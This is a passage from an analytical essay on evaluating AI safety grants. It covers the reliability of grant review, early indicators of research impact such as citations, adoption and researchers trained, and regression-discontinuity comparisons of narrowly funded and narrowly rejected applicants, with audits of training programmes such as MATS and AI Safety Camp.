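Reviewers therefore find it much easier to recognise weak applications than to rank strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* similarly reports that, with a hypothetical funding cutoff, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was fundable for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones, and that greater expertise made no difference.

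The largest of these studies, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), suggests that better reviewers wouldn't help much. Across 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, a single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29. Reaching 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, would take 8 to 14 reviewers per application. Consistent differences between individual reviewers accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed more than others, by about 15% of the average level of disagreement.

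Discussion can hide disagreement among reviewers without removing it. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, Carnes and Pier (2017) measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, so an applicant's chances still depended on which panel read the application.

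Even reviewers who agree may fail to pick out the best work. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a review of the evidence, describes an analysis of NIH grants that scored in the top 20%. Within that group, the scores predicted later performance barely better than chance (0.54, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Audits are therefore better suited to catching bad reasoning than to ranking good write-ups. Auditors will probably agree more often about whether a write-up contains a base rate than about how good its reasoning is. Hesselberg and colleagues also favour clearer criteria and more structured reviews, though they expect only small gains. If auditors were as consistent as the NIH's reviewers, a funder that wanted overall grades would need about six auditors per write-up to reach a reliability of 0.75.

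### What a written case can hide

A grantmaker who writes well can make a poor bet look sensible. Anyone who knows the checklist can fill in every item, and a language model can do it in seconds. An auditor can guard against this by checking the claims, for example by phoning a referee or looking up what happened to the comparison projects.

Good judgement can also look poor on paper. The LTFF member who wrote many of the longer explanations in 2019 warned that the thinking behind the grants was often hard to fit into a few paragraphs. A grantmaker may get excellent evidence of a researcher's ability from a conversation, but an auditor can't inspect that conversation, and a grantmaker favouring a friend would also write "I was impressed when we talked". The grantmaker's past record, including scored forecasts, can help an auditor decide how much to trust such statements.

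The timing of a write-up matters too. The LTFF's members voted and discussed the applications before one of the grant's supporters wrote the public explanation. That member thought some grants had arguments that were easier to defend publicly, but tried to give the real reasons instead. This was admirable, though readers have to take it on trust. Short, dated notes written by each member before the discussion would have been better evidence. They would also have preserved the views of less keen members and, like Open Philanthropy's recorded forecasts, could not have been influenced by hindsight.

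Finally, a funder can pass every audit for years while relying on a false premise. If its write-ups all assume that AI companies will adopt the safety research it funds, auditors who share that assumption will find the path to impact convincing, and only results can show that the assumption is wrong. Audits work best when the reasoning includes claims that someone can test later, such as the LTFF member's view that Metaculus would struggle without a full-time leader. Enough time has passed since 2019 to compare many of the fund's reasons with what its grantees did.

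### Faster decisions and the record they leave

Coefficient Giving has shortened its grant investigations, and a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator. In 2026, 12 days after the first conversation, it approved an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving is hurrying because it thinks that transformative AI may arrive within a few years and that a shortage of staff time is the main limit on its impact.

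Delaying a grant reduces its value, but writing down the reasons for it needn't take long. In its models, CAIS treated research as worth 20% less for each year of delay. At that rate, two more weeks of investigation would reduce the value of a $10 million grant by about $85,000, and another half-day by about $3,000. If the value fell by 50% a year, the losses would be about $260,000 and $9,500. A funder could easily be right to skip the two weeks, but for a grant of this size it is much harder to defend skipping the half-day needed to record the main objection and what would change the decision, even when staff are busy. For a grant of a few thousand dollars, a couple of sentences may be enough.

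Having fewer approvers could weaken the record more than having less time. An investigator who has to persuade several colleagues has a reason to write the argument down, and they may raise objections the investigator missed. With one approver, a conversation may be enough to get approval. Coefficient Giving says it removed steps especially for grants "clearly above our bar", but those are the grants most exposed to the optimizer's curse.

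When Coefficient Giving announced the changes, it didn't say what investigators still have to write down. If they keep dated notes, an outsider could audit a random sample of the 2026 grants long before most of the results arrive. Without such notes, a later reviewer would have to rely on what staff remember after learning which grants succeeded.

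## Early signs of research impact

Funders who can't wait years for a grant's final results look for leading indicators, which are early results they use to predict later, more important ones. In AI safety, the usual indicators are papers and citations, adoption by AI companies or governments, the number of new researchers, and experts' opinions of the work.

### What a leading indicator has to do

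A leading indicator has to reflect the grant's effect on the final outcome, not just correlate with that outcome. Suppose strong researchers each write ten papers and do 10 units of good, while weak researchers each write two papers and do 2 units. The number of papers perfectly predicts the good done. A funder then pays for an editor who helps a weak researcher get four papers out of the same work. If the funder relied on the earlier correlation, it would estimate that the grant did 2 units of good, when it actually did none.

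The statistician Ross Prentice stated the condition that a good indicator must meet in 1989, for clinical trials. It is called surrogacy:

W ⊥ Y | S, X

Here W is whether the grant was made, Y is the final outcome, S is the set of early results, X is what was known about the grantee beforehand, and ⊥ means "is independent of". In words, once an evaluator knows the early results and the grantee's background, knowing whether the grant was made doesn't help predict the final outcome.

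Surrogacy can fail in two ways. Something unmeasured may drive both the early results and the final outcome, as talent does in the example of the editor. Or the grant may affect the outcome in a way that the early results don't measure. For example, a fellowship might produce no papers but introduce two people who later start an important organisation.

### Combining several early results

One indicator rarely captures every route, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. Their method has three steps:

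1. In a group of people whose long-term outcomes are known, work out how well each early result predicts the long-term one. The prediction is the surrogate index, E[Y | S, X].
2. In a newer experiment, where only the early results are known, calculate the index for each participant.
3. Compare the average index of people who received the treatment with that of people who didn't.

In the simplest case, the index is a weighted sum. If past data showed that each paper was associated with 2 units of good and each new researcher with 10, a grant that added an average of three papers and half a researcher would score 2 × 3 + 10 × 0.5 = 11. The method also requires early results to predict the final outcome equally well in both groups (comparability).

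Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian job programme for welfare recipients. A randomised trial in Riverside had followed people for nine years and found that the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside the later Riverside data, built an index from 13,725 people in three other places, and tried to estimate the nine-year effect from the early months of the Riverside data.

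| Early data used | Estimate from the index | Estimate if the early effect simply continued |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 1.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 3 quarters | 4.2 points | 10.4 points |
| 6 quarters | 6.1 points | 11.7 points |
| 12 quarters | 6.5 points | 10.8 points |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the nine-year result, seven and a half years early. But the researchers could be sure that six quarters were enough only because they already had the nine-year data. The estimate also depended heavily on the surrogacy assumption. Without it, the same six quarters were compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise.

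The method has held up fairly well elsewhere. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, which the LTFF helped to fund, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) tested it on nine trials of development programmes, such as cash grants and deworming, with outcomes measured 5 to 20 years later. The index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, probably partly because the early surveys missed some of the ways the programmes affected later outcomes, but its standard errors were about half as large as those from the long-run data.

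Technology companies have far more practice than any funder at judging long-term effects from early signs, since the largest run over 10,000 experiments a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of experts from 15 online platforms, who agreed that an early effect seldom has the opposite sign to the long-run one. But this did happen when Facebook turned off some of its quality filters, mainly those against clickbait and pages full of adverts, for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month, but less active after two years. The experts concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, even for checking the short-term measures.

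### No final outcome to learn from

AI safety funders can't build such an index for the outcome they care about most, which is whether advanced AI ends in catastrophe. The first step requires past cases where both the early results and the final outcome are known, and there are none yet.

Waiting won't solve this, because all AI safety grants share one world and therefore one final outcome. A thousand grants would still provide only one value of Y, whereas Riverside had thousands of participants, some of whom found work and some of whom didn't. A funder also can't test the surrogacy and comparability assumptions in the meantime. Athey and colleagues prove that these assumptions have no testable implications when the data on treatment and the data on final outcomes come from separate groups, and AI safety has no group with data on final outcomes.

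Funders could still test parts of the chain. The LTFF began making grants in 2017, so funders could check whether a grantee's results after two years predict valuable outcomes after eight, such as other researchers still building on the work. The comparability assumption would still be a problem, because few organisations employed safety researchers in 2017 and many do now. The kind of early paper that led to a career then may not have the same effect today.

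### Papers and citations

Papers are easy to count, and their citations give some idea of whether anyone used them. The main evidence on how early citations relate to later ones is discouraging for funders seeking hits.

In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) studied about 660,000 papers published in 2001. They scored a paper as novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from distant fields. They classed the top 1% in each field as "highly novel". Over 15 years, a highly novel paper had 57% higher odds of being among the 1% most cited than a paper with no new pairs. It also had 15% higher odds of being among the least cited tenth rather than in the middle. Hits-based funders say they want this combination of higher risk and higher potential impact.

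Early citation counts understated the impact of highly novel papers. These papers were less likely than others to be top cited when less than three years of citations were counted, and became more likely only from the fourth year. Moderately novel papers took nine years to gain an advantage. One 2004 paper, on a way of imaging brain tissue that later helped efforts to map the brain, didn't reach the top 1% in biology until 2012. Much of the eventual recognition for novel papers came from other fields, where highly novel work had 95% higher odds of being top cited. Novelty brought no advantage within a paper's own field.

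A funder that bases renewals on two years of citations will therefore tend to drop the kind of work it set out to find. This bias shouldn't be exaggerated, because novelty is also a weak signal. If a typical paper has a 1% chance of becoming a top-cited one, odds 57% higher give a highly novel paper a chance of about 1.6%.

If Coefficient Giving is right about how soon transformative AI may arrive, an AI safety idea that takes nine years to catch on may catch on too late. Slow citations would then be partly a measurement error and partly a real sign that nobody is using the work in time.

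All of this evidence compares early citations with later ones, and neither measures whether the research reduced risk. An AI company can use a safety method without publishing anything about it, and researchers can cite a paper as a convenient example of a mistake.

### Adoption by companies and governments

Adoption is closer than citation to the goal of reducing risk, because a technique that no developer uses can hardly make systems safer unless it leads to a better technique. But adoption also comes later than citation, and nobody seems to have tested how well it predicts a reduction in risk.

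The main reason for doubt is that companies adopt things for reasons other than safety. Suppose 5% of the methods a funder pays for would reduce risk if companies used them. Companies adopt 40% of these and, because some useless methods are cheap or please customers, 10% of the rest. The chance that an adopted method is useful is then

(0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 17%

Adoption has more than tripled the chance that the method is useful, but the method is still probably useless. A funder could learn more by asking what changed after the adoption. Delaying a release because of a test's results is much stronger evidence than mentioning the test in a report. Likewise, a government may adopt a recommendation and never enforce it.

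### Researchers trained

Many AI safety grants pay for training, and the natural indicator is how many people become researchers as a result. AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into project teams with a research mentor, commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to estimate this number. For *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) surveyed participants and searched for information on their later careers.

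Arb looked up 101 people from three past camps. Twenty-one had first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp project or work that followed from it. Arb then removed those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, who might well have published anyway. That left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, who plausibly changed direction because of the camp.

The survey gave a wider range of estimates. Four of the 24 people who replied (17%) thought the camp had been pivotal in getting them into the field. But only about a tenth of all participants replied, and if the camp was pivotal for nobody else, the share falls to 4 in 249, or 1.6%. Holton's final estimate was 5–10%, with 70% confidence.

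The cost per new researcher is calculated from the camp's proposed yearly budget of $60,000 to $300,000 and an assumed 100 participants. Arb's headline range of $12,000 to $30,000 is made up of the two middle results. The last column shows the same calculation with the survey's lowest figure.

| Yearly budget | If 10% become researchers | If 5% do | If 1.6% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 | $37,000 |
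| $300,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 | $187,000 |

Even the 7.9% is quite uncertain, because it is based on only eight people out of 101, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. A bigger problem is that the camp only "plausibly" led these eight into research. People who apply to a safety camp are already interested in safety, as Holton and Yagudin acknowledge, and some of the eight would have found another way into the field. If half of them would have, the cost per additional researcher doubles. Claims about where a programme's alumni now work have the same weakness when there is no comparison group.

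The assessment also had conflicts of interest, which it disclosed. Both of Arb's directors had attended the camp, and they and the camp's organisers commented on the draft, although Holton investigated independently. The assessment presents one of the directors, Gavin Leech, as a typical researcher produced by the camp. Still, few training programmes have paid for an outside assessment and then published a figure as unflattering as 1.6%.

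Holton had expected to find almost nobody whose path had changed, and was surprised. Holton tentatively judged that creating a new researcher for about $40,000 was slightly better than paying an existing one about $80,000 for a year. For comparison, a year of LTFF funding for someone to build their skills cost $53,000 on average.

MATS, the larger mentoring programme, objected to that comparison. It argued that good mentoring was scarcer than money, so a funder couldn't simply choose between funding new researchers and funding more work from established ones. It also thought the assessment had missed an important benefit, which is that both programmes help people learn to lead research projects, and the field is short of people who can.

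MATS added that much of its own value came from speeding up people who would probably have entered the field anyway, whom a count of converts leaves out. Suppose one programme brings 50 people into the field a year early, and another converts eight people who each stay for five years. The first adds 50 years of research and the second 40, but the first has no converts. Arb agreed that cost per researcher isn't a clean way to compare programmes for people at different stages. Some people attend the camp and then MATS, and both programmes could count them.

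Arb didn't measure the quality of the new researchers' work, and it assumed that more safety research is good. If quality is heavy-tailed, a programme that produces one outstanding researcher may be worth more than one that produces ten ordinary ones.

### Expert ratings

Experts can judge quality directly, including work that nobody has cited or adopted yet. How well they recognise it early is another matter.

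Lawrence Chan's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023) includes a rare attempt to check early impressions of researchers against later ones. An anonymous senior safety researcher listed 60 people they had met before 2021 who were then junior and already motivated by AI safety. For each person, the researcher guessed how promising that person had seemed at the time, then rated how promising they seemed now, often after looking up what they had done since.

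The average rating rose by 0.05 on a ten-point scale, so the first impressions were neither too generous nor too harsh overall. Individual ratings moved much more. Their changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points, which is large given that most scores lay between 5 and 8. The correlation between early and later ratings would be 0.06 if the scores at each date had a standard deviation of 1 point, and 0.58 if they had a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

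The two people who now looked strongest had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". A funder that backed only the most promising fifth would probably have missed both. Those who had at first seemed most promising generally looked about the same later or slightly less promising, as the optimizer's curse would predict.

This was one person's memory, and the person said not to take it too seriously. Hindsight probably made the early ratings look more accurate than they were, because people tend to remember having expected what happened. The later ratings were also the same person's opinions, so a lasting prejudice would have looked like accuracy. Chan's other evidence is a set of careers, including Chan's own, that recovered from early rejections. These show that a bad first impression can be wrong, but the post doesn't include researchers who were rejected and then left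 the field.

Reviewers of finished work have more evidence than they could get from a single meeting. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisited an experiment they had run as programme chairs of NeurIPS in 2014, when two separate committees reviewed a tenth of the submissions. They found that half of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective. The scores of rejected papers correlated with citations seven years later, but those of accepted papers did not. Citations are a flawed measure, which may partly explain the missing correlation. But the result fits the pattern in grant review, so ratings are probably more useful for deciding which grants to stop than for predicting which of the remaining grants will be a major success.

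### When grantees aim at the indicator

An indicator can become unreliable once grantees learn that their funding depends on it, a problem known as Goodhart's Law. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who judges adverts by clicks. Clicks predict sales as long as the adverts are informative, but a clickbait advert attracts clicks without increasing sales. In their terms, data from the earlier adverts no longer represent the new one.

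If funders paid training programmes for each participant who went from no publications to one, a programme could easily recruit people with a paper almost finished. Its score would rise while its effect on the field fell, without anyone lying. Similarly, a research group paid per paper could split one result into three papers.

A journal's Impact Factor, a common measure of prestige, depends on citations in the first two years after publication. Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers appeared in journals with Impact Factors about 17% lower than the journals that published comparable papers. They suggest that editors who want a high Impact Factor may be turning away work that takes longer to be noticed.

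Several indicators are harder to game than one. A clickbait advert can get clicks, for example, but it can't easily also make people spend time on the shop's website. A funder could count papers and also pay an outsider to try to reproduce a few chosen at random. Money raised later from other funders is a poor extra indicator, because those funders may be looking at the same papers.

### When nobody agrees on the sign

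When safety work also makes AI more capable, a high score on every indicator may be a sign of harm. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it, thousands of papers cite it, and every major AI company has used it. It makes models better at doing what people ask, but also easier to sell, a harm that Michael Dickens attributed to much past safety research. Safety researchers still disagree about whether the technique did more good than harm.

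The disagreement extends to whole areas of research. A reader of Chan's post observed that many safety researchers consider most of some colleagues' work roughly useless, or even harmful. Averaging their ratings would hide this disagreement. If five experts rate a project at +10 and five at −8, the average is +1, the same as if all ten had thought it slightly useful. A funder should want to know which is the case.

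More data on the indicator won't settle such a dispute. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 60% chance that a method does 1 unit of good each time it is adopted, and a 40% chance that it does 1 unit of harm each time. Ten adoptions have an expected value of 2, compared with 0.2 for one, but together they do either 10 units of good or 10 of harm, and the evaluator is no closer to knowing which. It would help to have evidence about the method itself, such as whether it reveals dangerous behaviour that developers would otherwise have missed, and how much sooner it lets them release a stronger model.

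## Comparing funded applicants with narrowly rejected ones

Grantees usually do better later than rejected applicants, but this would happen even if the money made no difference, because funders try to pick the better applicants. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* covers 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and North America. Of the researchers who won an early-career grant, 26% later won a further grant from the same funder, while 15% of those who were rejected later won one. Among applicants closest to the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%, a gap of about 3 points before rounding. So most of the overall 11-point gap reflected differences between the applicants rather than the effect of the grant.

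Applicants just below the funding line, called near misses, are often the best available guide to what those just above it would have done without the grant.

### How a cutoff helps

Suppose a panel scores applications out of 100 and funds everything that gets 70 or more. Applicants who score 71 and 69 are probably about equally good, and a different reviewer could easily have reversed their order. If the applicants just above 70 later do much better than those just below, the grant is the likely reason.

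Regression discontinuity turns this idea into an equation:

Yᵢ = α + τDᵢ + f(Sᵢ − c) + εᵢ

Here Yᵢ is the later result for applicant i, Sᵢ is the score and c is the cutoff. Dᵢ is 1 if the score reaches the cutoff and 0 if it doesn't. The function f is a smooth curve showing how results improve with scores, α is a constant and εᵢ is everything else that affects the result. The grant's effect is τ, the size of the jump at the cutoff. If the cutoff is 70, and 40% of applicants just below it and 50% of those just above it end up working in the field, τ is 10 percentage points.

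Some funders treat the score as a guide. If crossing the cutoff raises the chance of funding by only 60 percentage points, researchers divide the jump in results by the jump in the chance of funding. A 6-point jump in results then means the grant itself adds 6 / 0.6 = 10 points. Researchers call this method a "fuzzy" regression discontinuity.

Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy’s Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, sets out four conditions for reading τ as the effect of the grant:

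- **The award doesn't affect the score.** Howell left out firms that had won before, since an earlier award might have improved their rank.
- **The cutoff doesn't depend on who is near it.** The officials who ranked the energy firms didn't know how many awards there would be.
- **The curve f has the right shape.** If results rise steeply among the best applicants and the researcher fits a straight line, the bend can look like a jump.
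- **Nobody can place an applicant precisely on one side of the cutoff.**

The last condition fails if a panel moves its favourites across the cutoff, for example from 69 to 71. That would leave unusually few applicants just below the cutoff and unusually many just above it, a pattern the McCrary test is designed to detect. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) applied the test to applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and found no significant break. It also found no significant differences between the two groups on 11 characteristics from before the decision, such as past publications. Both checks need plenty of applicants. A programme with 40 people near the line could adjust several scores without either check detecting it, so it would do better to record the scores before anyone discusses whom to fund.

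Another check is to look for jumps in outcomes away from the funding line, where there should be none. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) compared applicants at neighbouring ranks throughout a Dutch competition and found that the applicants' chances of winning a later grant differed significantly only at the funding line.

### Rejected applicants who find money elsewhere

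Suppose that funding raises a researcher's chance of staying in a field from 40% to 60%, and half of the near misses get equivalent funding from another funder. Then 50% of the near misses stay, and the jump at the cutoff is 10 points instead of 20. The 10-point figure measures what the first funder's own grants added for these applicants (leaving aside what the other funder would have done with its money), while the 20-point figure measures the effect of getting funding rather than none.

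Wang and colleagues collected records of the applicants' other grants to see whether the near misses had replaced the lost funding. Over the next five years, the narrow winners got more money from the US National Science Foundation than the near misses, who didn't make up the difference from other agencies.

*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) studied early-career awards from the UK's Medical Research Council. Of the 451 finalists the council rejected, it excluded the 45 who had won an award elsewhere. This probably removed some of the strongest rejected applicants, which would make the council's awards look more effective than they were.

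### What grants changed for scientists

Grants seem to have only a small effect on how much scientists publish. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, used every application for an NIH postdoctoral fellowship from 1980 to 2000. A fellowship led to about one additional publication over the next five years, a rise of 20%. In their study of full NIH research grants, worth about $1.7 million each, a grant also led to only about one additional publication in five years. They considered this estimate too low, partly because they couldn't see what other funding the rejected applicants had found.

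Stavropoulou and Viney found no significant overall effect of winning on publications or citations among 814 finalists from 2006 to 2016. They used propensity score weighting rather than a cutoff. They estimated each finalist's chance of winning from recorded characteristics such as age, past citations and earlier funding, then weighted the finalists so that winners and losers matched on these. This can't adjust for anything the council's board noticed that isn't in the records, such as a brilliant proposal. Both that weakness and the dropped applicants would tend to exaggerate the benefit of an award, so the lack of a significant overall effect is fairly convincing.

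The same study reports that women who won an award were cited more than women who didn't, with no such gain for men. The difference in gain between women and men is less certain than this suggests. Its p-value, calculated from the published standard errors, is about 0.045 on one of the three citation measures and between 0.08 and 0.09 on the other two.

Awards have a much clearer effect on careers. The Dutch grants that Bol and colleagues studied gave recent PhDs €250,000, and the funder followed its scores strictly. The table compares the two ranks on either side of the funding cutoff.

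| Later outcome | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Was a full professor in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in later grants than the near misses, not counting the original €250,000. Sociologists call this tendency for success to bring more success the Matthew effect. Publications and citations, however, showed no jump at the funding cutoff.

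Some of the near misses stopped applying. A quarter of the near misses who applied for a mid-career grant won one, so if they had applied as often as the winners, about 15% of all near misses would have won instead of 10%. The difference in application rates therefore accounts for roughly a third of the gap between the two groups. The rest comes from the winners' higher success rate when they applied (44%). The six-funder study also found that winners were more likely to apply again (36% did within five years, compared with 29% of losers), but it didn't find that reviewers scored them higher.

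These results are awkward for funders that count grantees' later jobs and grants as impact. A narrowly funded applicant may get a professorship that would otherwise have gone to an equally good applicant who was narrowly rejected. In that case, the grant changes who gets the job but adds little to the field.

### The near misses who did better

Wang and colleagues compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won a major NIH grant between 1990 and 2005 with 623 who narrowly missed one. The grants were worth $1.3 million on average. Over the next five years, the two groups published about the same number of papers, but 16.1% of the rejected applicants' papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. The researchers concluded that failure had made the rejected applicants stronger.

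That comparison covers only scientists who stayed in the NIH system, and a near miss gave a junior scientist an additional 12.6% chance of leaving it for good within ten years. If the weaker near misses were the ones who left, that could produce the same pattern even if failure helped no one. Suppose each group has 50 strong scientists, who produce hits with 20% of their papers, and 50 ordinary ones, who do so with 10%. If all the winners stay, their average is 15%. If all the strong near misses stay but only 30 of the ordinary ones do, the remaining near misses average 16.25% without anyone having improved.

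Wang and colleagues anticipated this objection. They removed the least successful narrow winners until the same share of each group remained, and the near misses still did better. In the toy example, this adjustment would have closed the gap exactly.

The adjustment can fail, though, when the two groups leave for different reasons. The six-funder study simulated a case in which a random 20% of winners apply again, but only the most cited 10% of losers do. Removing the weaker half of the returning winners leaves 10% of each group, but the comparison is then between the better half of a random sample and the top tenth of the losers.

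The study's real data support this explanation. Among people who applied again five years later, near misses had higher citation rates than narrow winners, as in the NIH study. Among all near misses and narrow winners, there was no real difference. The advantage also disappeared at every funder among people who applied again after ten years. A peer reviewer of the study noted that even the five-year result seemed to come from only one of the six funders, the Austrian Science Fund. Rejection probably didn't improve anyone's research, and an evaluator of AI safety grants should follow up everyone who applied, including those who left the field.

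### Grants to small firms

Some of the largest effects come from a US programme that helps small firms develop new technology. Howell studied the programme's Department of Energy competitions from 1995 to 2013, which averaged 11 applicants and fewer than two awards each. To combine 428 small competitions, Howell numbered the ranks outward from each cutoff, so that the lowest-ranked winner was always 1 and the highest-ranked loser −1.

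A first-stage award of up to $150,000 raised a firm's later citation-weighted patents by about 250%, its employment by 19%, and its revenue by 15%. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, found that an award roughly doubled a firm's chance of getting venture capital.

Winners of the first stage could apply for a second award of up to $1 million, which had no significant effect on firms' growth. Too few firms competed at this stage to use a cutoff, so Howell compared winners and losers directly. That comparison should have favoured the winners, which makes the lack of an effect more believable. The result may partly reflect which firms applied. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell explains that almost 40% of first-stage winners didn't seek the second award, and that many of these had already attracted venture capital. The second award's rules deterred such firms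 by excluding those that had changed strategy or were mostly owned by investors.

### Why the results differ

A grant makes the most difference to people who have no other way to continue. Howell found larger effects among young firms and those short of money, and each earlier award from the programme reduced the effect on patents by 20%. A scientist who doesn't get an NIH grant usually still has a salary, colleagues and a laboratory. By this logic, an AI safety grant to a newcomer without a job should have a larger effect than one to an established professor, though nobody has tested this.

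Programme design matters too. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compares two kinds of US Air Force competition that ran at the same time with the same review process. In conventional competitions, the Air Force specified the product it wanted, such as a substitute for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In open competitions, firms could propose anything the Air Force might need. Winning an open competition raised a firm's chance of a later military contract (outside the small-firm programme) by 11.4 percentage points and its chance of venture capital by 12 percentage points. Winning a conventional one had no positive effect on either.

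AI safety funders that take open applications shouldn't assume they will get the same benefit. The Air Force programme probably worked partly because success could lead to much larger government contracts, and few AI safety grantees have a customer that could offer them something similar.

Some of the disagreement disappears when each outcome is compared separately. The Dutch and British studies both found that an award brings in more research money, but they found no overall gain in publications or citations. The studies of firms measured patents and growth instead.

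### An audit of AI safety training

Many programmes that train AI safety researchers could use this method because they already score applicants and reject most of them. In 2026 the evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters audited 17 of these programmes, using AI to find their published claims and then checking each figure by hand.

| What the programme had published | Programmes, out of 17 |
|---|---|
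| A comparison group of any kind | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort started | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate for the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats alongside its main figure | 2 |

BlueDot Impact had raised $35 million and said that 25% of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months. It didn't define "impactful" or give the number of graduates. Every programme that discussed what would have happened without it relied on its participants' opinions.

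MATS, the mentoring programme, was one of the most open. In its alumni survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS. The published figure combines these two quite different answers. Only 46% of alumni replied. If the question applied to all alumni, the true share could be anywhere from 36% to 90%, depending on how the rest would have answered. Respondents also had to guess how their careers would have gone without the programme, and even honest guesses may be poor.

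Thomas-Walters also highlighted the finding that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen might well have entered the field anyway. But they may have wanted the mentoring enough to go without pay, in which case the finding is better evidence about the stipend than about the rest of the programme.

The audit proposes a study that programmes could run on past cohorts:

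1. Take the application scores from past rounds and find the people just above and just below the cutoff.
2. Use public sources, such as LinkedIn profiles and conference proceedings, to see who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision.
3. Compare the two groups, with publications as a second outcome.

The comparison doesn't require a survey, but the programme would need past applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data. It could ask future applicants for consent on the application form. Commenters on the audit worried that a programme might do the analysis privately and publish the results only if it liked them, so Thomas-Walters recommended publicly registering the outcomes and analysis beforehand. Ideally, the people looking up applicants' careers wouldn't know who had been accepted.

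Looking applicants up online could introduce bias, because funded applicants may be easier to find. The six-funder study found publication records for 97% of funded applicants and 95% of unfunded ones. The difference could be larger in AI safety, where a training programme may list its alumni online and a rejected applicant may have no public connection with the field.

Even a perfect study of this kind wouldn't show whether the field had gained anyone. If a fellowship graduate gets a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have taken, the graduate benefits but the amount of safety research doesn't change. The same question applies to the Dutch professorships. To answer it, an evaluator would have to ask employers who else they might have hired.

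### Replies from the programmes

Ryan Kidd of MATS repeated the programme's earlier point that it mainly aims to speed up careers, but added that many alumni wouldn't have been hired without it. Thomas-Walters pointed out that the proposed study can measure the speed-up by comparing how long each group took to find a first safety job. The evaluator would have to record starting dates, not just check employment at 18 months, because if narrow winners find jobs after 8 months and near misses after 14, the two groups will look identical at 18.

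Kidd also objected to a commenter's suggestion that MATS choose one cohort by lottery from its best applicants. Mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and the best mentors might leave if they had to accept fellows they hadn't chosen. Kidd expects AGI within a few years, so one weaker cohort could be a significant loss, and the programme's most important results take another 6 to 18 months to appear.

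This is a good argument against randomising the strongest applicants, but it doesn't affect the retrospective study, which doesn't change who gets a place. Many past cohorts finished long enough ago that their results are now visible. A programme would also lose much less from a lottery restricted to borderline applicants than from one among the strongest. Senior researchers' early impressions can be poor guides to who will do well, as the ratings of 60 junior researchers suggest, so a programme may lose little by choosing at random among people it can barely tell apart.

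Mentors' choices complicate the analysis, because one mentor's score may not mean the same as another's. If each mentor ranks applicants, an evaluator can follow Howell's treatment of the energy competitions by numbering the ranks outward from each mentor's own cutoff and then combining the lists.

A commenter who had worked with ML4Good, another training organisation, said that not every cutoff is arbitrary. ML4Good might admit 15 people because only 15 met its standard, even though it had room for 25. Regression discontinuity can use a fixed standard, which may even help because staff can't move it to include a favourite. The method requires the people just above and just below the cutoff to be alike, and the commenter expected little difference between the 15th and 16th candidates. It would fail if staff chose whom to admit and then gave scores to match.

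The audit prompted ML4Good to publish an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. ML4Good said that the assessment included a survey response rate, the full cost per outcome and caveats, and that it had chosen its measures before surveying alumni. The assessment had no comparison group, but ML4Good planned to try to include one for its next cohort. According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has also studied MATS in detail but has not published the results.

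### How many people a study would need

Suppose that 40% of near misses end up working in AI safety and that a programme raises this to 50%. The number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With rates of 0.4 and 0.5, this is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 people per group. Larger effects are much easier to detect.

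| Rise in safety employment | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 40% to 50% | 385 |
| 40% to 60% | 95 |
| 40% to 70% | 40 |

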